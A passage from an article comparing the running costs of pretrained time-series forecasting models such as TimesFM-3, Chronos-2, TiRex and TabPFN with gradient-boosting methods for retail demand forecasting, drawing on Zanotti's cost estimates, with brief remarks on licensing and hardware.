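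Users don't have to train a pretrained model, but it must process the whole history again for each new forecast. At 0.8 seconds per 100 series, a retailer with 28,000 series would need under four minutes of computing a day, or about 23 hours a year. At Zanotti's price of $3.50 an hour, that would cost about $80 a year. This is a small sum, though it is about twice what LightGBM cost in Zanotti's M5 tests with weekly retraining and eight times what CatBoost cost.

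For Zanotti's imagined retailer with a billion series, the same calculation gives about $2.8 million a year. Forecasting once a week would cut that to about $400,000, close to the cost of daily forecasts with CatBoost. These figures are rough, because the 0.8 seconds is a median over tasks with very different histories, and each price or promotion series adds to the computation. A smaller model such as TiRex, which took a quarter of the time in fev-bench, would cost less. TabPFN would cost far more, because it takes more than eight hours to forecast 28,000 series once.

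Small firms may care more about the terms of use. Google released TimesFM-3's weights under a non-commercial licence, so a shop cannot simply download the model and use it to order stock. Chronos-2 can run on an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor.
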